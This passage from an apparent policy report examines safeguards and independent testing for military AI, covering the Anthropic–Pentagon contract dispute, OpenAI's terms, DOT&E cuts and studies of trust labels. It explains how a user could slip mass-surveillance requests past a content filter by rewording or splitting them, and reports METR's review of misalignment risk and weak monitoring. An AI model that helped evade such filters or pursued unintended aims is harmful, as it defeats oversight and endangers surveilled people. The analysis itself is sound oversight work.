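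One reason was speed. In a speech that month at SpaceX, Hegseth complained of staffing and committee cycles "measured in months and years" and argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Another was a belief that some companies tune their models to favor particular social views, which Hegseth thought made their answers less truthful. Supporters of the strategy also argue that commanders need to know before an operation that a tool will do any lawful job they give it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, refers to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses.

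The argument about control has merit, since a commander who plans around a tool that then refuses a lawful order may put troops in danger. But it is about who decides, and accepting it tells a buyer nothing about how well a model works. An auditor checking whether a program was responsible in the 2021 sense would ask for test plans and monitoring records. The auditor could check the new element by reading only the supplier's terms, so a model that fails half its tests could still satisfy it.

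Removing a supplier's limits can also weaken the existing assurance. If the supplier excluded weapons control from the permitted uses, there was little reason to test for it, and deleting the exclusion does not supply the missing test results. The department's own reliability principle, which calls for "well-defined uses", would still require someone to do that testing, and GAO's audit treats the 2020 principles as still in force.

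### Who can enforce a safeguard, and who can verify it

When an AI company says publicly that its military work has safeguards, it may mean any of four kinds, which differ in who can enforce them.

| Safeguard | Who can enforce it | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The supplier, by cutting off the customer, if the contract allows | The supplier, if it can see how the customer uses the product |
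| Contract clause | Either party, through the contract's remedies | The parties, if the contract gives them access to logs |
| Technical filter | Whoever runs the filter and can change its settings | Testers who can try it on the version in use |
| Human approval | The military chain of command | Military investigators with access to the records |

Suppose a company forbids mass surveillance of Americans, and an analyst asks its model to trace the movements of 10,000 people in one city, using phone-location data that the government bought from a broker. If a usage policy is the only safeguard, the company has to learn of the request before it can enforce the policy. On a classified network its staff may not see any requests, so the policy depends on the customer's honesty.

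A contract clause gives the company a legal argument, but the company still needs to know what happened, and the two sides may disagree about whether buying data from a broker counts as surveillance. The standard disputes clause in federal contracts also generally requires a supplier to keep working during a dispute. The people whose movements the analyst traced are not parties to the contract and will probably never hear of it.

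A filter acts immediately, without anyone having to report anything, but users can try again. If a filter stops 95 percent of forbidden requests and the analyst tries ten wordings, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. The analyst could also ask about one address at a time, so that no single request looks like mass surveillance. A filter strict enough to catch those requests would also block lawful work, such as locating a kidnapped soldier's phone.

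The department emphasizes human approval as its safeguard. Under its strategy documents, military leaders and authorized staff make the decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A record of approvals can show who agreed to a strike and when, but not how carefully that person reviewed it. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war in Iran. If a hypothetical team of ten officers had each spent 12 hours that day doing nothing but approving those targets, they would have had about seven minutes per target. Faster targeting leaves any unit less time for each approval unless commanders add approvers.

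The number of users makes all of this harder. The department's technology chief said in June 2026 that 1.5 million of its people were using commercial AI tools through its GenAI.mil service, up from 80,000 the previous December (*Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*, 2026). Most of that use is probably office work, but nobody can read that many people's requests.

### Anthropic's two limits

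In 2026 a dispute tested how far a supplier can hold the military to a contract clause. The Department of Defense began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department. The company relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans".

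Hegseth's January strategy directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, leaving no room for "responsible" or "safeguarded." On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to the court's chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

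Amodei's public reason for the first limit was that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. Suppliers rarely insist that their own product is unfit for a job the customer might want done, and the statement is a kind of negative assurance claim. It is also vague, since Amodei gave no failure rate and no threshold for future models to meet. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which can turn scattered records, which the government may lawfully buy, into a detailed picture of someone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not rule out the surveillance Anthropic feared.

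The department's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, replied that it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, nor weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a private company having a veto over lawful operations. The two sides were therefore closer on how the military should use Claude than on who should decide, and neither would rely on the other's assurances about its future conduct.

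On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company would be labeled a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, but he also wrote that it would keep serving the department for up to six months. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* noted the tension between those statements. A department might need time to replace a risky tool, but allowing up to six more months of use suggests that officials did not expect immediate sabotage.

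### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Anthropic (2026) explains the difference in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington. The case there concerns a designation under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The California case concerned a separate designation under an older law specific to the military, along with the wider orders of February 27.

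The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on August 27. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI. "The record is slim," she wrote of the government's evidence. The ruling does not oblige the military to buy Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a customer may reject a supplier's terms, but the government may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for offering them.

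On September 25 the Washington court upheld the other designation by two to one. The ruling allowed the department to keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it on defense work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

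Katsas's reasoning points to a real problem with learned systems. A buyer cannot inspect a large model's parameters for hidden controls the way it can inspect a truck for a remote shutoff, and tests of the current version would not show what the supplier might do to the next one. But the same is true of every company that supplies and updates such a model, including those that accepted the department's terms. There is more reason to fear interference from Anthropic only if a supplier that openly refuses a clause is more likely to interfere secretly, and one could also argue that a company planning to interfere would have accepted the terms.

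Outside lawyers disagree about the result. Thayer thinks Lin gave too little weight to what the military must be able to demand from a critical supplier. The administrative-law blog Notice & Comment pointed out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, but instead invoked a rarely used law to stop the use of Claude at once. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full D.C. Circuit reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive, and expects the full court to rehear this one.

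Anthropic asked for that rehearing on October 13. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

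Whatever the full court does, other suppliers may already see that a company that insists on a limit risks losing far more than the contract in question. On May 1 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their tools on classified networks for "lawful operational use", a phrase that leaves the limits to the law and the department's reading of it.

### The terms OpenAI published

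OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of the February 27 posts, and published extracts from it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement lets the department use the models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI also listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no using its models to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social-credit scoring.

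The contract wording is narrower than the red lines. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department's main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot. The red line reads as a ban on OpenAI's models ever directing an autonomous weapon, but under the clause, whether they may do so depends on what the department's policy requires in that situation.

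OpenAI answered part of this objection by explaining that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the department could not widen the permitted uses later by loosening its own rules. That would be a substantial protection, but outsiders cannot confirm how it works because OpenAI published only extracts of the contract.

The surveillance terms changed within days, after public criticism. The revised wording bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. The analyst with the broker's phone records would now be in breach. The word "intentionally" makes it debatable whether the limit covers Americans whose data turns up in a search aimed at someone else.

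Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, read the original extracts as not giving OpenAI the free-standing right to forbid lawful uses that Anthropic had wanted. On that reading, the clauses mostly restate existing law. They could still be useful, because breaking the law would then also breach the contract and give OpenAI grounds to stop work.

OpenAI's better argument is about its technical safeguards. It wrote that it would supply models only through the cloud, keep control of its own filters and have security-cleared staff involved. The company can enforce limits directly by running the filters, and through the cloud it may see misuse that a supplier of installed software would miss. OpenAI argued that these safeguards gave its agreement stronger protections than Anthropic's earlier one. Testers could check this claim by sending forbidden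 requests to the deployed system and counting how many get through. OpenAI has not published such a count for the classified service.

These arrangements seem inconsistent with the department's case against Anthropic. A supplier that controls the filters on a classified service can also use them to block something the department considers lawful. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the department let OpenAI have the kind of control it told a court it feared from Anthropic. The most likely explanation is that officials trusted OpenAI to use that control as the department wished. In that case, the safeguard depends as much on the relationship between the two organizations as on the technology.

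### An outside review of Anthropic's own claim

AI companies also publish broader claims about the safety of their models. Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In October 2026, METR, an outside organization that evaluates advanced AI, assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

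METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that a higher risk would have been discovered.

An assurance case can fail in this way even when its conclusion is true. If the risk is low because of what the models cannot do, each more capable model weakens the argument, and the claim can become false without anyone making a mistake. A claim based on proven safeguards could remain true after an upgrade if the safeguards still worked on the new model. A customer who read only "low risk" would not know which kind of claim it was. The review also supports part of Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about labs' "safety cases", since it took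 someone outside the company to point out how much the argument relied on the models' weakness.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Unlike Evolv with its longer test report, Anthropic showed its unpublished material to a reviewer who was free to report that it made the company look worse. This arrangement is much better, but it still depends on the company's consent, and readers have to trust METR's description of the withheld examples.

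In its review, METR judged whether Anthropic's models might act against their developers' intentions. The review does not cover military performance, so a contracting officer could not cite its conclusion as evidence that Claude summarizes an intelligence report correctly or recognizes an unlawful order.

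## Independent testing of suppliers' claims since 2025

METR could see Anthropic's unpublished examples only because Anthropic agreed to show them. The Department of Defense depends less on its suppliers' cooperation because Congress gave it a test office, DOT&E. But in practice the Secretary of Defense strongly influences how many people work there. Since May 2025 the department has cut the office's staff, and the office has dropped about a third of the programs it oversaw and taken its public reports off its website.

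### What makes a check independent

How independent a test is depends on who pays for it, who picks the conditions, who holds the data and who is allowed to publish the result.

Whoever chooses the test footage can largely determine the result, even if the test is conducted honestly. Suppose the vehicle detector finds 95 percent of vehicles in desert daylight but only 60 percent at dusk. If nine-tenths of the footage is from desert daylight and the rest is from dusk, the detector scores 91.5 percent and meets its target of 90. If the footage is split evenly, it scores 77.5 percent and fails.

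A laboratory that hopes for more work from the supplier has a reason to accept the supplier's choice of footage. Government testers can face similar pressure. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that their testers rely on acquisition programs for funding and have no money of their own to invest in tools. As a result, the office that wants a system to pass may also decide how well equipped its testers are.

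Control of the test data matters because developers who have seen the images can train the model on them, which makes a high score weak evidence of how the model will perform on new images. A supplier that can veto publication will tend to release the flattering reports, as Evolv did with the shorter version of its test.

By design, DOT&E is independent of the program offices in all four respects. It has its own budget, can reject a test plan, sees the raw data and reports to Congress. According to its annual report, it rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy in fiscal 2025 because the programs had not set aside enough resources to check their simulations. It also judged the testing behind 26 evaluations and found it adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. In some cases, the service had fielded the system early without an operational test, or had fielded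 a different version from the one tested. DOT&E could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and rated only four of them as effective.

### The cuts of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military positions. The order gave officials seven days to end all contractor support (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025).

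GAO audited the results and published its findings in June 2026. The office had 126 authorized civilian positions before the order, 106 of them filled, according to GAO figures in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026, authorized positions had risen from 30 to 45. GAO's breakdown by area for May 2025 adds up to only 89, so it apparently leaves out some of the 126.

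| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The cyber team is nearly back to its former size, so the office may still be well placed to check claims that a network is "secure". The land warfare team has about a quarter of its former positions.

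The office's action officers, who assess individual weapon programs, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Military Times reports that they pointed to a particular gap in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. A legal right to test data also doesn't guarantee access to it when someone else runs the database. The officers lost access for about two months because the order had stopped the work of the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit contractor that managed the central collection.

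The reorganization also eliminated the posts of the office's senior civilian deputies, who had roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. It gave their duties to action officers, who already had other work. Action officers may find it harder than the deputies did to get a general to listen when they say a test is inadequate.

### Fewer programs under oversight

The oversight list fell abruptly to 173 programs in fiscal 2025, after containing between 237 and 266 over the previous four years. In fiscal 2024, the office added 25 programs and removed 26, according to DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for that year.

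Some of the removals were routine. GAO found that the reasons included completed testing, canceled programs, merged entries, and the office's judgment that a program no longer needed oversight. Merging entries can shorten the list without reducing oversight. The last reason is harder to assess, because an office that has lost most of its staff may become more willing to conclude that a program does not need oversight. In August 2026 two members of Congress asked the department to what extent the staff cuts had caused the removals.

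The list of programs shrank less than the staff did. There were about two programs for each authorized civilian position before the order and nearly four in January 2026. This ratio is a crude measure because the positions include administrative staff and programs differ greatly in size, but it is consistent with what the action officers told GAO.

DOT&E's coverage is thinnest on the faster acquisition routes, which many software and AI products take. In February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. The services can still test the rest, but DOT&E does not approve their test strategies. Action officers were concerned that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire testing. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require DOT&E to oversee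 these programs in some form.

The audit's most quoted warning is that troops may receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls related to effectiveness, suitability, survivability, or lethality". The lack of documentation matters because a unit that has only the supplier's description won't know to plan around, for example, a detector that fails at dusk.

The warning came from the action officers, who know the work best but also have an interest in saving their office. GAO reached a similar but more cautious conclusion, that the cuts limit how widely and deeply the office can oversee testing. It did not report any confirmed case of the office missing a defect in a fielded system because of the cuts. Such cases would be hard to find so soon, partly because the people who would have documented them have left.

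### The department's case

In his order, Hegseth gave two main reasons for the cuts: an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, and removing them would save more than $300 million a year. In a video that DefenseScoop reported on, he added that the change would help ensure "that warfighters get what they need faster."

The complaint about duplication is reasonable in principle. The services have their own test agencies, contractors also run tests, and a program may have to produce similar evidence for each. DOT&E's plan to combine contractor, developmental and operational testing should reduce that repetition. The office also wants to use data from security reviews and the first months of use, build diagnostic tools into software so that faults show up early, and have testers help write testable requirements.

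Hegseth made the broader argument in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A soldier who waits three years for a jammer-proof radio is in danger during those years, and no test report includes that danger. For a product that mostly works and is easy to update, early fielding may well be safer. The argument is weaker when nobody has measured how the product fails, because early fielding may then increase the operational risk that the department hopes to reduce.

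The savings are harder to assess. Cutting 96 positions would save $300 million only if each one cost more than $3 million a year, so most of the money must come from contractors and other spending. By May 2026 the department had not given Congress an analysis justifying the reorganization, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). It had also missed a deadline to report on how the cuts affected testing.

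The office's output in fiscal 2025 partly supports the department's position. DOT&E approved 87 individual test plans, up from 65 the year before, and published 43 reports, down from 47. But about eight months of that fiscal year came before the order, and the number of approvals does not show how closely the office reviewed the plans. The fiscal 2026 figures will be much better evidence.

### What GAO had already found about test policy

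In a separate December 2025 audit of the department's test policies, GAO had agreed with much of the department's diagnosis. It compared the policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated short cycles, ask users for feedback throughout and give testers access to digital twins (virtual models of the product). The policies included some of these practices for software and urgent purchases, but largely omitted them for major programs and the middle tier, where the department spends most of its weapons money. GAO also reviewed documents from eight programs and found no evidence that they had used these practices.

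Air Force test officials said that in the past they usually waited until the final report was signed to share their findings with a program, so engineers lost time they could have spent on repairs. Hegseth and GAO would presumably both want to end that practice.

GAO and Hegseth differ on what slows programs down. GAO called testing "the canary in the coal mine" because it often reveals that a program's plans were unrealistic from the start. On this view, less testing would leave the flaws in place and delay finding them. Bringing testers in earlier also takes more of their time, because they must attend design meetings and run many small tests as well as a large one at the end. In November 2025, however, Hegseth ordered officials to "reduce test oversight" and modernize test facilities. GAO had finished its draft by then and did not assess the order.

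Earlier cooperation also reduces testers' independence, because a tester who has spent two years helping a supplier improve its detector may be reluctant to fail it. One remedy is to share most results immediately but reserve a final set of footage that neither the supplier nor the cooperating testers have used.

All 13 of GAO's recommendations were still open in March 2026, according to GAO's tracking. The department planned to revise its main test policies by the end of 2026, and DOT&E is supposed to help write them with its reduced staff. The Army and Navy planned to revise their test policies by the end of 2027, and the purchasing policies were to be revised by January 2028.

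### What the AI test rules require

The Defense Department has published both binding rules and optional advice on testing AI. According to slides from a webinar by CSIAC (2025), one of the department's information centers, instructions and manuals set out what testers have to do, while guidebooks suggest how to do it. GAO makes the same distinction and describes guidance as generally optional.

The main binding document is the December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI. Even in that manual, how binding each provision is depends on the verb it uses.

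| Wording in the manual | Examples |
|---|---|
| "Must" | Testers keep back data for independent tests; survivability tests include attempts to poison the training data or fool the model; each program plans how to monitor the system |
| "Should" | The data for training and testing resembles real operations |
| "May" | Testers examine the model by itself, and track its bias and its resistance to attack during training |
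| Not covered | Generative AI, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error |

Under the Department of Defense manual, testers must evaluate whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior, and program managers must give testers the model's training data and technical details. But each program's requirements determine the passing score. Testers may also struggle to get the supplier's data unless the contract provides for it, and their role under the manual is only to "inform" the contract. DOT&E approves any exceptions for programs on the oversight list, so removing a program from the list takes away an outside check on whether it follows these rules.

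The developmental testing guidebook of February 2025 is advisory, so program managers are not required to follow it. The Department of Defense describes it as "consensus-based guidance", and it recommends involving testers early, writing testable requirements and using formal methods alongside physical tests. A companion volume for autonomous systems, the Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), followed in September and is also advisory.

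The biggest gap is generative AI, which the guidebook also left to later editions. The department's most specific test rules for AI therefore don't cover the language models in Maven and on GenAI.mil, although the general rules on operational testing still apply. A supplier could truthfully say that its chatbot complies with all the AI test requirements in the manual, because none of them applies to it.

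### The withdrawn test reports

On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the change, according to Bloomberg, as cited in Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. The reports are now on a restricted network that requires a Common Access Card, an identity card for military personnel, government staff and some contractors. Some suppliers' employees may therefore have access to critical reports on their companies' products that journalists can't read.

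The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. This is a serious argument because AI makes combining such facts much faster. A single report that a radar often breaks down reveals little, but an enemy who combined it with reports on spare parts, software faults and the ships that carry the radar might learn where to attack.

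Keeping information from an enemy is a weaker argument for hiding old reports, which foreign intelligence services have had years to copy. The department also left many of the files online, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found on August 17 that anyone with a report's web address could still open it. POGO has since published its own archive. The removal therefore mainly affects people who don't know where to look. Restricting future reports could keep new information from an enemy, but an official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether the department plans to do that.

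If the annual report is classified or restricted, federal law requires the Director to also give Congress a version that is "unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". That provision concerns what Congress receives, so it may not by itself require the department to post the report online. POGO cites a second law, which requires the department to post online the reports it must by law send to Congress, and concludes that the removal "appears to violate federal laws."

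Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the committees that oversee the military, wrote to Hegseth on August 12. They argued that Congress had always intended the unclassified reports to be public, and that removing them looked like an attempt to avoid disclosing whether expensive weapons work. They asked Hegseth to restore the reports, reverse the staff cuts and explain the analysis behind both decisions by August 26.

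The department has restricted these reports before. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it kept the annual report off its public website, though journalists and the public could still get printed copies. Tom Christie, who directed the office at the time, described the thinking to the Center for Public Integrity as "why advertise that our weapons don't work". During the Biden administration, the department planned to mark the reports as controlled information but dropped the plan after public criticism.

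GAO's audits can't fully replace DOT&E's reports, because GAO does not test weapons itself and its reports may not be made public. In July 2026 the department blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35, saying it contained controlled information. For smaller programs, DOT&E's reports may be the only public source. DOT&E found that the Army's "Assured" navigation devices outperformed their predecessors, and without its published findings readers would have had only the Army's own description.

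According to Defense News, readers still needed an access card to open the collection at the end of August 2026. No change had been reported by early December. DOT&E published its latest annual report in March 2026, so the next is due in early 2027 if it keeps to that schedule.

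## What assurance labels reveal and how they change reliance

The Pentagon's test reports have become harder to find, so many people who judge a military system have little to go on except words like "tested" and "trusted". Such a label might help a buyer tell good products from poor ones. It might also change how much people rely on a product. These effects need separate evidence, because a label can change reliance even if it is useless for comparing products.

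### When a label is informative

Economists call an action a signal if it reveals something that the other party cannot observe directly. A label works as a signal of quality only if it is harder or more expensive to get for a poor product than for a good one. Suppose 60 percent of the vehicle detectors on the market are good, and a buyer can't tell which. Here is what the buyer could conclude from three hypothetical labels.

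| Label | Good detectors that have it | Poor detectors that have it | Chance that a labeled detector is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proven" in a brochure | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| A pass in an independent test | 90% | 20% | 87% |
| An easy seal that weak suppliers want most | 50% | 80% | 48% |

Any supplier can print "proven", so the word doesn't change the buyer's 60 percent estimate that a detector is good. The easy seal misleads a buyer who treats it as a sign of quality, because a detector with the seal is less likely to be good than one picked at random.

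How much buyers learn from the independent test depends on how many times a supplier can take it. A good detector needs about 1.1 attempts on average to pass, and a poor one needs five. If each attempt costs $100,000, a label that brings in $300,000 of extra profit is worth pursuing only for the good detector's supplier. If the label brings in $10 million, both suppliers will keep trying until they pass, and buyers will learn almost nothing from the label unless the tester limits the number of attempts or publishes the failures.

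### Trust seals on websites

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) looked for this problem among about half a million popular websites. Companies such as TRUSTe sold seals that a site could display on its sign-up and checkout pages. Edelman used data from a company called SiteAdvisor to find out which sites deserved trust. SiteAdvisor's software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

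Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without the seal. Visitors therefore had slightly more reason to worry about a site with the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for site popularity and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the measure.

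The seal was easy to get and keep. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. It also charged certified sites up to $7,999 a year, so it gave up revenue whenever it rejected an applicant.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, required companies to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and to belong to a local business bureau. Only three of 287 sites with the seal were untrustworthy, although with such small numbers the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. The stricter checks also limited the seal's reach. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications and later stopped accepting new applicants.

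TRUSTe's members seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had to assume, however, that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. He suggests that some users learn slowly. If they judge a seal by its early members, less trustworthy sites that join later can benefit from the reputation those members earned.

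TRUSTe (2006) had disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Both claims are consistent with Edelman's result, because a certifier can improve every site it accepts and still certify a group that is worse than average if the worst sites are the most likely to apply.

A better objection is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices, and its rules did not limit how much email a site sent or what software it offered. A site could therefore follow the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman replies that users took the seal as a general mark of good conduct. If so, they made the same mistake as buyers who assumed that the Windows 2000 certificate covered protection against determined attackers. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so he was not entirely independent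 of the company whose measurements he used.

### Whether the result carries over to the military

Military labels should be more informative than web seals. The Department of Defense can demand test data, run its own trial and sue over a false certification, while a web shopper sees a seal for a few seconds and can rarely check it. A defense supplier that hopes to sell to the same customer for decades also has a reputation to protect.

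Other differences make assurance labels less informative in defense contracting. Failures may stay secret or take years to appear, so a bad reputation spreads slowly. Many defense contracts are also worth enough that even the supplier of a poor product would pay for an expensive certification. And some labels cost nothing extra to overstate at first. MORSE, for example, could report a high cybersecurity score as easily as a company that had earned one.

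Edelman's study therefore shows that lax certification can attract weak applicants, but not that "trusted" defense software is worse than other defense software. To test that, researchers would have to compare the results of labeled and unlabeled military systems, and many of those results are classified or restricted.

### What people say about labeled AI

Most research on whether labels change behavior measures stated trust, which is what people say they would do. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults, matched to the country's population by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as planning a route. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI, learned about an existing Swiss label for digital services, then rated the same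 AI again as if it had earned the label.

Average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes cases and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8 and 5 points, respectively. These effects are small to medium and may be inflated. No control group gave a second rating without the label, and participants who had just read about a label could easily guess what the researchers expected.

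The label's criteria covered security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. In separate interviews, some of the 12 participants noticed that it included no measure of the AI's accuracy and warned that such a label could lead to "blind trust". Yet in the survey, the label raised trust most for high-stakes decisions.

Senior officers also respond to descriptions of oversight. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about invented AI systems for strategic decisions, varying the systems' features to see which affected trust. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports that the officers trusted a system more if it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose and left people some control. Outside regulation, particularly by international bodies, also increased their trust. These officers will influence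 how the military uses AI, but Lushenko did not observe them using any.

### What people do with "tested" advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured the behavior of about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject such advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

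Participants decided whether an airplane belonged to their own military or to an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the airplane hidden and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and others that it was "still undergoing testing". The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other.

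People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised that rate by about 1.7 percentage points, and the effect for a human analyst was almost the same. There were so many participants that even this small effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it would change only about one decision in 60.

The effect varied among participants. The description made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general. It mattered more to those who were good at the task. Participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20 percent of the time for the "tested" AI and 16 percent for the other, while those with low scores responded to both about equally.

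Experience with AI had a larger effect than the label. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index changed their answers 20 percent of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 percent for people with some background and fell to 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. The estimate for the top of the index is less certain because few participants scored that high, and only 25 of them answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

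A change of answer is not always over-reliance, since some of the advice was right.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. The last two rows of the table cover only the easier rounds in which an AI disagreed with the participant's first answer.

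| What participants did | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after "extensively tested" advice | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer after advice "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The overall rates of changing answers in the paper's summary statistics are about twice those in the first two rows, so the contrast between the labels is more dependable than the percentages. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested, but the description made almost no difference to how often the young members of the public changed theirs.

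Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of good calibration, and giving more weight to a tested tool is sensible. But the adviser described as tested in this experiment was no more accurate, so the cadets were responding to an unsupported claim. If officers learn to take testing seriously, a false claim of testing may influence them more than it would influence people who ignore such claims.

The cadets were better than the public at resisting bad advice. When the AI was wrong, they followed it an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the public, after adjustments for practice scores, attitudes to AI and other differences. West Point's training may explain this, but the study can't establish that. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Only 45 percent of the invited cadets took part, for a small amount of course credit. Cadets are also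 not yet officers, and none of them took the survey in combat.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

A larger military study points toward distrust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes two experiments with a replica of an AI system used for military targeting. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*.

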